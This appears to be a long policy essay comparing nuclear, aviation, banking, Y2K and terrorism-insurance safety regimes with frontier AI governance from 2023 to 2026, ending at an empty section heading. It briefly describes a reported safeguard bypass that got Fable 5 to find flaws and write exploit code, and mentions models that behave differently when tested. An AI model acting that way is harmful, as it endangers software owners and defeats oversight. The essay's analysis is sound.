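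INPO also has the backing of a regulator. According to Trout, it once gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission damaging information about a plant owner, which led to the dismissal of two senior executives. That worked because the commission could revoke the owner's licence. No federal agency licenses frontier AI, so an AI inspectorate would have no comparable regulator to report to. The oil industry is a discouraging precedent. After the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, a White House commission considered an oil-drilling version of INPO alongside strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010). The industry instead set up a safety centre within its own lobbying association.

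### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and killed all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had sent wrong readings to new software, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had not mentioned the software in its pilots' manuals. Nine days after the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling the fault, but it let other aircraft of the same model keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

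In December FAA staff estimated that, without a fix, about 15 more of the aircraft would crash over the life of the fleet. One had already crashed, though the whole fleet had flown for a few hundred aircraft-years at most. The estimate assumed some 4,800 aircraft and up to 45 years of service, or one crash in about 14,000 aircraft-years, far below the rate so far. At that rate, the 350 or so aircraft then flying had only about a 1% chance of another crash in the next four and a half months, which made a short wait look safe.

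An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, 132 days after the model's first crash, killing 157 people. China grounded the model the next day and European regulators the day after. The FAA followed on 13 March, when tracking data showed that the two flights had moved in similar ways. The aircraft stayed out of American service for 20 months, and in 2020 Congress tightened the system under which Boeing employees did much of the certification work for the FAA. Regulators seem to have learned from this. In January 2024, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft the day after a panel blew out of another MAX in flight, even though nobody died.

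Amodei has proposed an agency like the FAA with legal power to block unsafe AI models, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. In 2018 the FAA had that power over aircraft and an alarming estimate, but it still waited to act. An AI agency would need testers who do not work for the developer and a rule, written in advance, for when a finding requires it to act.

Aviation is a better model for learning from near misses. In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misread an ambiguous instruction, and 92 people died. A United crew had nearly hit the same mountain six weeks earlier, and United had warned its own pilots but not TWA's. In 1976 NASA opened a confidential reporting system to collect such warnings before anyone dies. Pilots of any airline can report mistakes to it, and the FAA usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation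 if they report it promptly.

AI has no comparable routine. August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, describes auditing a university chatbot that was supposed to answer general questions but had begun opening students' personal records. The engineers had fixed the problem but kept no record of it, and no rule required one. August wants developers to register frontier models, report incidents by a legal deadline and admit auditors to their test environments. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes an incident database modelled on NASA's, partly because insurers need the data. Some of the studies reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* recommend similar investigations of AI accidents. This part of the aviation model depends only on different companies making similar mistakes, so it could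 apply to AI even if AI doesn't resemble an aircraft.

### Stress tests for banks

After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, investors could not tell which other American banks would survive, so they avoided lending to any of them. In February 2009 the government announced that it would test the 19 largest. Supervisors gave every bank the same scenario, a deep recession in which unemployment averaged 10.3% in 2010 and house prices kept falling, and estimated how much money each would lose. The calculation was simple in outline:

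shortfall = required capital − (starting capital + earnings − losses in the scenario)

Capital is the money that absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose money. A bank with $60 billion of capital that earned $20 billion and lost $50 billion would have $30 billion left. If the supervisors required $40 billion, it would have to raise another $10 billion.

The government published the results of its bank stress tests on 7 May 2009, about eight months after Lehman failed. Ten of the 19 banks needed more capital, $75 billion in total. They had six months to raise the money, and the Treasury promised to supply whatever investors would not. All but one managed without new public money. The published figures helped investors distinguish weak banks from strong ones, though other emergency lending also helped to restore confidence. Congress made the tests annual in 2010.

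European regulators ran similar tests with less success. Passing a test is reassuring only if its scenario includes the danger that later arises. Ireland's main banks passed in July 2010, and the country needed an international rescue that November. Dexia, a Belgian-French bank, passed in July 2011 and collapsed three months later.

Supervision of whole companies is the part of bank regulation that has attracted the most interest for AI. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes rules for any developer that spends more than a set amount a year on AI research. The usual alternative is to regulate any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, but Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that such thresholds soon miss dangerous models. In 2024 OpenAI's small o1-mini model outperformed many frontier models at programming, although it almost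 certainly fell below the threshold in a bill that California's governor vetoed that year. Supervising the company would also cover models it uses internally and never sells.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily up to 30 days before release, and testing could later become compulsory. Lawfare makes a similar case and notes that the developers' existing club, the Frontier Model Forum, lacks legal authority and compulsory membership. But compulsory membership is not enough either, since FINRA and its predecessor supervised Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering his fraud.

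A stress test for AI developers could give every company the same scenario, such as the theft of a model or an agent that copies itself to other computers. Supervisors could then compare how quickly each company noticed and responded. They could not calculate a shortfall as they can for banks, which can express almost every danger as a loss of money and cover it by raising more. AI developers have no single quantity that measures both the danger and the remedy.

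### A computer fault with a deadline

To save memory, early programmers stored years as two digits. A program that calculated someone's age in 2000 might subtract a birth year of 65 from 00 and get −65. Programmers had known about this for decades, but most organisations began serious repairs only in the mid-1990s. In 1998 Congress gave companies some legal protection when they shared information about the fault. By common estimates, owners of computer systems worldwide spent at least $300 billion on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

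People have disputed ever since whether the money was well spent. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that most organisations could have waited and repaired whatever failed. Countries such as Italy and Russia prepared much less than the United States and also had little trouble. Defenders of the spending reply that these countries relied less on computers and used software that others had already repaired. They also point out that programmers found many real faults before the deadline. Both sides are probably partly right. Repairs to banks and power networks were worth making in advance, but an office could usually tolerate a wrong date on an invoice.

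In arguments about AI, sceptics cite the year 2000 computer problem as a panic, while supporters of early action cite it as a case where precaution worked. The comparison is most useful for deciding what to do when a new model finds flaws in widely used software. If open-weight models gain the same hacking ability four to seven months later, as AISI's tests suggest, software owners have a rough deadline for repairs, and they should start with hospitals and power networks. The comparison is much less useful for loss of control, because engineers in 1999 could test a computer by setting its clock forward, but nobody can test a future AI model before it exists.

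### Accident rates and the seven features

| Feature | Boilers | Three Mile Island | 737 MAX | Bank tests | Year 2000 fault | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth against reaction time | National inspectors after 33 years | INPO after nine months | Second crash after 132 days, grounding three days later | Panic within days, results after eight months | Fixed date, known for decades | New models within months, laws after years |
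| Delay before visible harm | Weakness hidden, then sudden | Hours for the reactor | Minutes once the sensor failed | Losses hidden for months | Decades | Possibly months inside companies |
| Reversibility | Deaths permanent | Reactor lost, region still habitable | Deaths permanent, grounding reversible | Governments could add capital | Most errors correctable | Published models cannot be recalled |
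| Number of actors | Thousands of owners | Several dozen companies | One manufacturer | 19 banks | Millions of owners | Few developers, many users of open models |
| Instruments | Pressure tests, counts of explosions | Radiation monitors, reactor-years | Flight recorders, crashes per flight | Capital and past loan losses | Clocks set forward | Many tests, no accident rate |
| Adaptation | Owners tampered with valves | Staff could grow complacent | Manufacturer influenced certification | Banks moved risks out of view | None | Some models behave differently in tests |
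| Cost | Inspection, stronger boilers | Delays, dearer plants | Idle aircraft, about $20 billion for Boeing | $75 billion in new capital | At least $300 billion | Small for reporting, large for a halt |

The biggest difference is in the row on instruments. An accident rate needs a count of accidents and a count of opportunities for one, such as flights or years of reactor operation. Developers report AI incidents unevenly, and nobody publishes how many hours AI agents work worldwide. After *n* independent trials without an accident, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*, so 3,000 safe reactor-years suggest fewer than one accident per 1,000 reactor-years. But a long safe record helps only if the technology stays the same, and each new AI model partly restarts the count because its abilities and faults may be different.

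Engineers' calculations cannot fully replace that experience. An official 1975 study estimated that serious damage to a reactor core would occur about once in 20,000 reactor-years. Insurers' premiums implied once in 400, according to a 1981 study that Trout cites. With 70 reactors, the first rate means one such event every 286 years, and the second means one every six. The later accident record was closer to the insurers' figure. Premiums overstate the risk insurers expect because they include a margin for costs and caution, but that margin alone could hardly explain a fiftyfold gap.

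### Pricing a disaster that has not happened

Insurers did much worse with a danger they had not thought about. Before September 2001 they usually included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks that month cost them $32.5 billion, and many then excluded terrorism. Congress responded in 2002 with a programme that requires insurers to offer terrorism cover and commits the government to paying most of the losses above a threshold.

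Since 2016 the Treasury has also given insurers a hypothetical attack each year and asked them to estimate their losses. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malicious software disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. The Treasury supplies exact coordinates, and insurers estimate the property damage, lost business and injury claims, then work out who would pay. All but the smallest insurers must take part. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion. The terrorism programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes the same exercise for AI.

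Many losses from an AI disaster would resemble losses from other causes. A hospital without its computers loses about as much money whether a criminal or an AI agent disabled them, so insurers already have some of the knowledge they would need. The exercise would also make officials describe a disaster in detail, which could reveal cheap precautions.

However, insurers estimate only the loss if the attack happens, which is *L* in the threshold for acting early, and not *p*, the chance that it will. Carpenter and colleagues expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to implausible catastrophes. That doesn't follow from the loss estimates alone, since a very unlikely disaster can have a very large and well-calculated cost.

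The method also fails in the worst cases. Trout (2024) points out that a government could not pay for an existential catastrophe either. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* concludes that licensing and testing are needed beforehand when nobody could compensate for the harm. But somebody still has to decide which catastrophes are credible, as with Gardiner's version of precaution.

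### How fast institutions can be built

Some advocates point to international bodies that governments created soon after a shock. A former senior OECD official argues in IPS Journal that governments can move quickly when they want to, citing the International Energy Agency and the Financial Action Task Force. Oil-importing countries set up the energy agency in November 1974, after Arab producers cut oil supplies in October 1973. Its members agreed to hold emergency stocks and to share oil if supplies fell by 7%, a trigger anyone could check by counting barrels. The Group of Seven created the task force in July 1989 to combat money laundering, and the task force issued 40 recommendations the following year.

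In both examples, governments founded an international body in about a year or less, but effective action took longer. The energy agency first coordinated a release of oil stocks in 1991, and the United Nations estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1% of criminal money moving through the financial system. The founding governments also wanted much the same thing. The oil importers did not need the exporters to join, whereas an AI body without China would leave out one of the two leading countries. The IPS Journal article itself describes how a 2021 agreement on a minimum corporate tax unravelled after the United States withdrew. It is therefore reasonable to expect a new AI secretariat within a year of a shock, but not an enforceable limit on development.

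### Waiting for a small disaster

People who expect AI to follow this history usually assume that a serious accident will come, teach governments the right lesson, and leave society intact enough to survive. Many people in the industry share the first assumption. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, says that many insiders expect a major event within 6 to 12 months, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, power or water. Insiders who talk to reporters are not a random sample. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* also quotes a security executive who finds one of the worst scenarios "far-fetched".

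Governments may also learn about the wrong danger from the first large event. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), helped write an analysis of a future terrorist attack that uses AI. He and his colleagues count an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. They expect the terrorists to use either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. Governments would learn from such an attack where safeguards against criminals had failed, but little about whether a model could deceive its own developers.

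Even a very clear accident may not be enough to produce adequate oversight. Regulators let the 737 MAX keep flying after its first crash revealed the fault, and steamboats got a national inspectorate only after three major disasters. Suppose one in ten serious AI accidents were too severe to recover from, and governments needed three serious accidents before they acted properly. The chance that at least one of the three would be beyond recovery is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. The figures are invented, but they illustrate the danger of learning slowly when the size of an accident has no natural limit. By contrast, a boiler could kill only the people nearby, and an aircraft crash seldom kills more than a few hundred.

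### Would a large accident bring strict rules?

The online essay *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* argues that a major disaster caused by an AI laboratory would nearly shut down AI research. The Three Mile Island accident caused no confirmed deaths, yet according to the essay, the regulation that followed made new American reactors too expensive to build. Covid-19 killed millions without producing a comparable reaction. The essay attributes the difference to blame, because the public saw Covid-19 as a natural disease and Three Mile Island as a company's failure. Large technology companies are already unpopular, so they would be easy to blame.

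This explanation is plausible, but Three Mile Island is weaker evidence than it seems. American companies had already cancelled dozens of planned reactors by 1979 because electricity demand was growing more slowly and construction costs were rising. The United States also had a nuclear regulator that could tighten its rules at once, whereas Congress would first have to create an AI regulator.

Readers of the essay raised other doubts. Experts could spend a year arguing over whether a model, a hacker or a careless operator had caused an AI disaster. Lawmakers might also restrict public use of AI while military projects continued, or ban useful safety research by mistake. One reader agreed that a large disaster would bring strong regulation, but feared that a small one, which seemed more likely, would not.

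The events of 2026 give the doubters some support. Sanger and Volz reported in September, in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, that Washington at first made almost no substantive response when AI agents broke into other companies' computers that summer. Victor thinks that probably no incident so far is enough to inspire serious self-regulation. But nobody died in those incidents, so they are weak evidence of what would follow a disaster that killed hundreds of people.

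Regulation can come before a disaster. In 1957, before any serious accident at a commercial nuclear plant, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which set liability and insurance rules for nuclear power. It acted largely because electricity companies refused to build reactors without affordable insurance. AI developers have gone ahead without much insurance, so their insurers have less power to demand a law. If investors or large customers began to insist on insurance, developers might want legislation for the same reason the electricity companies did.

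AI developers are already trying to educate members of Congress, according to the Axios report, hoping to shape the laws that politicians reach for after a catastrophe. The report also lists obstacles to a strict law, including the economy's dependence on AI investment and the open-weight models already in circulation. Legislators who want different rules would need to write their own bill beforehand, since they might have only weeks to pass it.

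## What governments did about frontier AI from 2023 to June 2026

Governments first acted on frontier AI without a disaster to prompt them. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, had shown the public how quickly the technology was improving, and some people developing it were warning that later systems could be dangerous. Officials had very little evidence of their own, so many began by funding work to gather it. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and governments had to respond with whatever staff and legal powers they had acquired by then.

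### From vaccines to model testing

In April 2023 the British government set aside £100 million for a taskforce on *foundation models*, the general-purpose models behind chatbots. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* listed its aims as "sovereign capabilities" and the broad adoption of safe and reliable models, so the taskforce began partly as industrial policy. By June, when the technology investor Ian Hogarth became its chair, the government was putting safety research first. Both announcements compared the taskforce with the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* says ministers wanted to copy the earlier body's agility and delegated authority.

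The analogy with the Vaccine Taskforce was about how to run an organisation, so it did not depend on AI resembling a virus. But the Vaccine Taskforce could order several vaccines before anyone knew which would work, whereas the AI taskforce had no remedy to buy and hired researchers instead. The AI taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, had led the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team, according to Computer Weekly. After 11 weeks the taskforce reported that its researchers had more than 50 years of frontier AI experience between them. It had recruited quickly by civil service standards, but this figure did not show what its research had found. The government needed no new law to do any of this, and the taskforce had no legal power to demand a model from anyone.

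At the Bletchley Park summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The declaration did not commit them to any specific rules. A smaller group of governments and developers agreed that governments should help test models before release, and the British government turned its Frontier AI Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (AISI).

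Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the developers had still not given AISI access to models before release. Access improved later that year but still depended on the developers' consent. At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to say what level of risk would make them stop developing or releasing a model. When governments met again in Paris in February 2025, the organisers were more interested in investment, and neither the British nor the American government signed the declaration.

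### Reports to Washington

President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 went further than Britain had by requiring companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the government their plans, how they protected the model's files and the results of their safety tests. No publicly known model had used that much computing, so the rule was meant for the next generation of models.

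Biden relied for this on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, early in the Korean War. The act lets presidents survey and direct industries that matter to national defence, so using it for AI implied a comparison with strategic industries such as steel. That was a reasonable basis for asking companies what they could make, but the order gave officials no power to stop a dangerous model. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent system of quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* describes the revocation as a sign of a lighter-touch approach.

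The US government kept its testing unit but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release for dangers such as hacking and chemical weapons. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, writes that the Biden administration set up this testing to mirror institutes in Britain and the EU that had direct oversight of frontier models. That overstates the British institute's power, since AISI also works by agreement.

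### Binding laws in Europe, California and New York

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT was released. The Commission treated AI much like machinery or medical devices, which manufacturers must show to be safe before selling. This kind of product safety law assumes that the seller knows what the product is for, so the draft had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them in 2023.

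The Act's legal basis is the EU's power to set common rules for its internal market. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose *systemic risk*. Its developer must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents, or face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission can enforce them only from August 2026, more than five years after the Act was first proposed. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying other duties, for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The EU has since moved those duties, but not the ones for frontier models, from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

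In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models assess catastrophic risks, take precautions and be able to shut a model down. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Critics said it would slow innovation and discourage people from publishing open models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting among other things that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the ones it covered. An early draft had covered any model that could be expected to perform as well as one above the computing threshold, but legislators removed that clause under political pressure.

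Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report drew on the history of tobacco and fossil fuels, where companies had known about harms and withheld the evidence. The companies' reasons for withholding it plausibly apply to AI too, since developers also learn about dangers first and may lose money by disclosing them. The analogy therefore supports a duty to disclose, whether or not AI is comparable to cigarettes as a cause of death.

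SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026, is mostly such a duty. In its original form, the law requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and they may not punish employees who raise concerns. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The law's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so one violation would cost any of them less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

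New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December, after legislators agreed to replace much of it with rules like California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report an incident. Trump had ordered the Justice Department earlier in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, so New York and California may have to defend theirs.

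### Why computing thresholds aged quickly

| Measure | Year | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order (revoked) | 2023 | More than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences |
| EU AI Act | 2024 | More than 10²⁵ operations; the Commission can add others |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 2024 | More than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million |
| SB 53 | 2025 | More than 10²⁶ operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue |
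| Trump's executive order | 2026 | No computing threshold; a classified test of hacking ability |

An operation here is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. If a chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 20,000 such chips need about 145 days to do 10²⁶. Legislators liked this measure because developers can calculate it before training begins, and because there was no agreed test of danger to replace it.

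Fixed computing thresholds become outdated because developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation. Epoch AI estimated that the computation required halves every eight months. At that rate, performance that took 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ two years later, far below the American threshold and only just above the European one. SB 1047's second condition, a minimum training cost, would also have become outdated. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security projected that the cost of 10²⁶ operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. A model could then exceed the computing threshold but fall outside the law because it cost too little to train.

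Fixed thresholds also cover more and more models that are no longer exceptional. Only a handful of models had crossed the European threshold when legislators agreed on it, but by June 2025 Epoch AI had counted over 30. A regulator can raise the threshold to exclude ordinary models or lower it to include efficient ones, but can't do both with a single number.

Computing thresholds also do not reflect a model's safeguards. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted organisations. Both are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so any computing threshold would treat them identically, even though Fable 5 has additional systems that block dangerous requests.

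Thresholds are still an easy way to decide whom to question first, which is roughly how Biden's order used them, but they don't define well which models are dangerous. The EU gave the Commission power to change the threshold and to add models that fall below it, so officials can correct mistakes without a new law if they notice them in time.

### The warnings about Mythos

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because its own tests showed the model could find unknown software flaws faster and in greater numbers than people or existing tools. The company gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their systems first.

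American bank chiefs were among the first people outside the programme to get an official warning. On 7 April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called them to the Treasury, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, a White House adviser, confirmed the meeting on television. He said that the bankers were already in town and that Bessent and Powell "went through the cyber risks".

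The meeting needed no legal authority and was as fast as a government warning can be, but it was private. Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* reports that the chief executives of five systemically important banks attended, and proposes a formal procedure for such meetings. Smaller banks run much of the same software and have fewer people to fix it, so they arguably needed the warning more.

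Eight days later, on 15 April, Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and security minister, Dan Jarvis, told business leaders in an open letter that AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*). They asked companies to discuss the threat at board level, obtain a basic security certificate and sign up for free alerts from the National Cyber Security Centre. The government already recommended these precautions against ordinary hackers, and repeating them is sensible if AI mostly speeds up familiar attacks.

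The taskforce of 2023 proved useful here, because ministers could cite the government's own test instead of relying on the company's description of its product. But officials still lost precision when they passed the evidence on. Kendall and Jarvis wrote that frontier model capabilities were doubling every four months, although AISI's published doubling times were for the length of hacking tasks. A week later Ofcom, the communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services about the same AISI evaluation and called Mythos "incrementally more capable" at exploiting flaws. The two letters described the improvement differently, so an operator who received both would have had to read the evaluation itself to learn which description was accurate.

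Financial authorities already had supervisors inside the banks and rules on keeping services running, so they could do more than write letters. Bloomberg Government's *UK Banks 'Prepared' for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reports that an industry group convened by the Bank of England declared the sector "prepared" on 22 April. CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) reports that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, asked Anthropic to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the largest economies, and that Anthropic agreed.

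The Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) issued a joint statement on frontier AI models on 15 May 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models*, 2026). In the text, which the FCA published, they warn that current models already exceed what a skilled practitioner could achieve. They tell firms to repair flaws faster, check their suppliers and replace unsupported software. They add in a closing note that none of this is intended to introduce new expectations.

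Bailey (2026) gave a more careful account of the evidence in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee on 9 July. He wrote that models had carried out attacks without human direction in test environments, but that this alone did not show they could reliably attack well-defended targets. He added that they were expensive to use at scale. That expense may not protect anyone for long, since the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) estimates that an attack with one of the cheaper models can cost as little as $50 to $100.

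Bailey also warned that even defensive use of Mythos Preview could disrupt the financial system, a danger that earlier warnings had barely mentioned. By 22 May Anthropic claimed to have found 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software with the model. Even if no criminal uses them, banks and their suppliers have to check and repair far more software than usual, and hurried repairs can cause outages across firms that depend on one another.

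By July the authorities had issued guidance, held a webinar and questioned firms about their preparations. The Bank was considering stronger requirements, such as that firms be able to rebuild a critical system from scratch in an isolated environment, and was about to consult on new expectations for cyber risk. The most forceful new step was about to come under a 2023 law that lets the Treasury place technology companies under direct supervision if many banks depend on them. Parliament had passed the law for reasons that had little to do with AI.

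The April warning fit poorly with other financial policy in Washington. A 3 June letter to Bessent, on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2026), complained that his department was cutting the number of bank examiners and limiting their powers over unsafe security practices while the threat was growing.

### An order without licences, then a licence

Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI and hacking on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He had reportedly heard from his former AI adviser David Sacks and from technology executives, according to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026). The draft asked for access to advanced models 90 days before publication, but the version he signed on 2 June shortened this to about a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI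 executive order* (2026).

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) cites only the president's general authority. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer then choose those partners together. The head of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The order also gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies share newly found flaws and coordinate repairs.

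The classified test avoids the main weakness of computing thresholds because it measures what a model can do. But officials can apply it only once there is a model to test, and developers cannot easily dispute a result when the method is secret. It would also miss a model that was dangerous in biology but ordinary at hacking. The order says its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

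Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which the company had released on 9 June. The requirement covered even foreign nationals who were inside the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that no government had previously caused a developer to withdraw a model from general use. Italy's data protection authority had forced ChatGPT offline in 2023, but only for users in Italy.

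The government did not publish its evidence. Anthropic wrote the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that officials had described a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but only verbally. By Anthropic's account, the method was to ask the model to read some software and fix its flaws. The company later said the source was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that less capable models found the same flaws and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

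If that is right, the suspension averted almost no harm, because an attacker could have used another model. In the threshold for acting early, *a* would have been close to zero, and no estimate of *p* or *L* could have justified the cost. However, the comparison comes from the company that lost the business, and officials may have feared that the same trick would reveal abilities the Amazon researchers had not looked for. Although the government had helped test the safeguards before the launch, the public had been using Fable 5 for only three days, and a suspension can be lifted.

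The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models in stages. On 26 June it let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 because, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said, "appropriate safeguards are in place" (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). It removed the remaining restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses a larger number of harmless programming requests. The company promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and to report serious ways around their safeguards quickly. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

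The legal basis was also an analogy, because the Commerce Department had to treat a foreigner's use of Fable 5 as an export. Export law lets the department tell a company privately, in what officials call an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using Fable 5 only weakly resembles an export. Giving a foreign national controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export, but only if doing so releases the technology, and someone who types a question into Fable 5 never sees the model's files.

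The government's best reply is that users can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting its answers and training another model on them. But people can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, and the export rules don't apply this kind of control to that version. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered foreign nationals from every country. Three days after the order, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein judged in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the authority was plausible but the facts were murky. A legal software company sued on 23 June.

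The Biden administration issued a rule in January 2025 that would have provided a firmer legal basis by putting the files of the most advanced models on the export control list, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it that May. The rule might not have covered a user's questions either, but it would have settled that some AI models were controlled goods.

### Prudent sequencing or avoidance

Between 2023 and 2026, governments mostly sought information about frontier AI before they tried to control it. Britain hired testers, and the EU, California and New York required tests or reports. President Biden asked for reports, and President Trump asked for early access. The Fable order was an exception, because it stopped people from using a model.

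On a sympathetic reading, this was the right sequence. A government that had fixed its rules in 2023 would probably have chosen a computing threshold that soon missed capable models. Starting with testing and reporting also fits the calculation that favoured preparing and then waiting. AISI's quick assessment of Mythos is good evidence that spending on such preparation can be useful.

A less sympathetic reading is that governments liked these measures because they upset nobody powerful. Industry complaints preceded the veto of SB 1047 and the cut from 90 days to 30. Britain's government said in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate on the most powerful models, but had introduced no such bill by October 2026. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said then that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

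One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a government said in advance what finding would lead it to the next step, as Alexander had asked about the swine flu vaccine. The British government never did, and when AISI reported a doubling time of eight months and then of about four, neither figure led to anything beyond a warning. Sequencing fits the American federal record even less well, since companies had a duty to report in 2023 but only an invitation in June 2026, when the models were far more capable. That reversal followed an election, so it reflects a change of president more than a plan of either kind.

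The EU and California both passed binding laws before any AI disaster and kept the frontier model duties despite pressure to drop them, so avoidance does not describe them well. The main weaknesses of their laws are officials' limited powers to act on a worrying report and, in California, low fines.

In the earlier calculation, preparation meant training staff and passing the necessary laws in advance. Most governments trained staff but did not pass the laws. When American officials decided in June 2026 that a model had to be withdrawn at once, they had testers but no law written for this purpose, and they relied on a general power to require export licences. Anthropic, which complied, said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

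## What governments did after AI agents broke into real systems, July to December 2026

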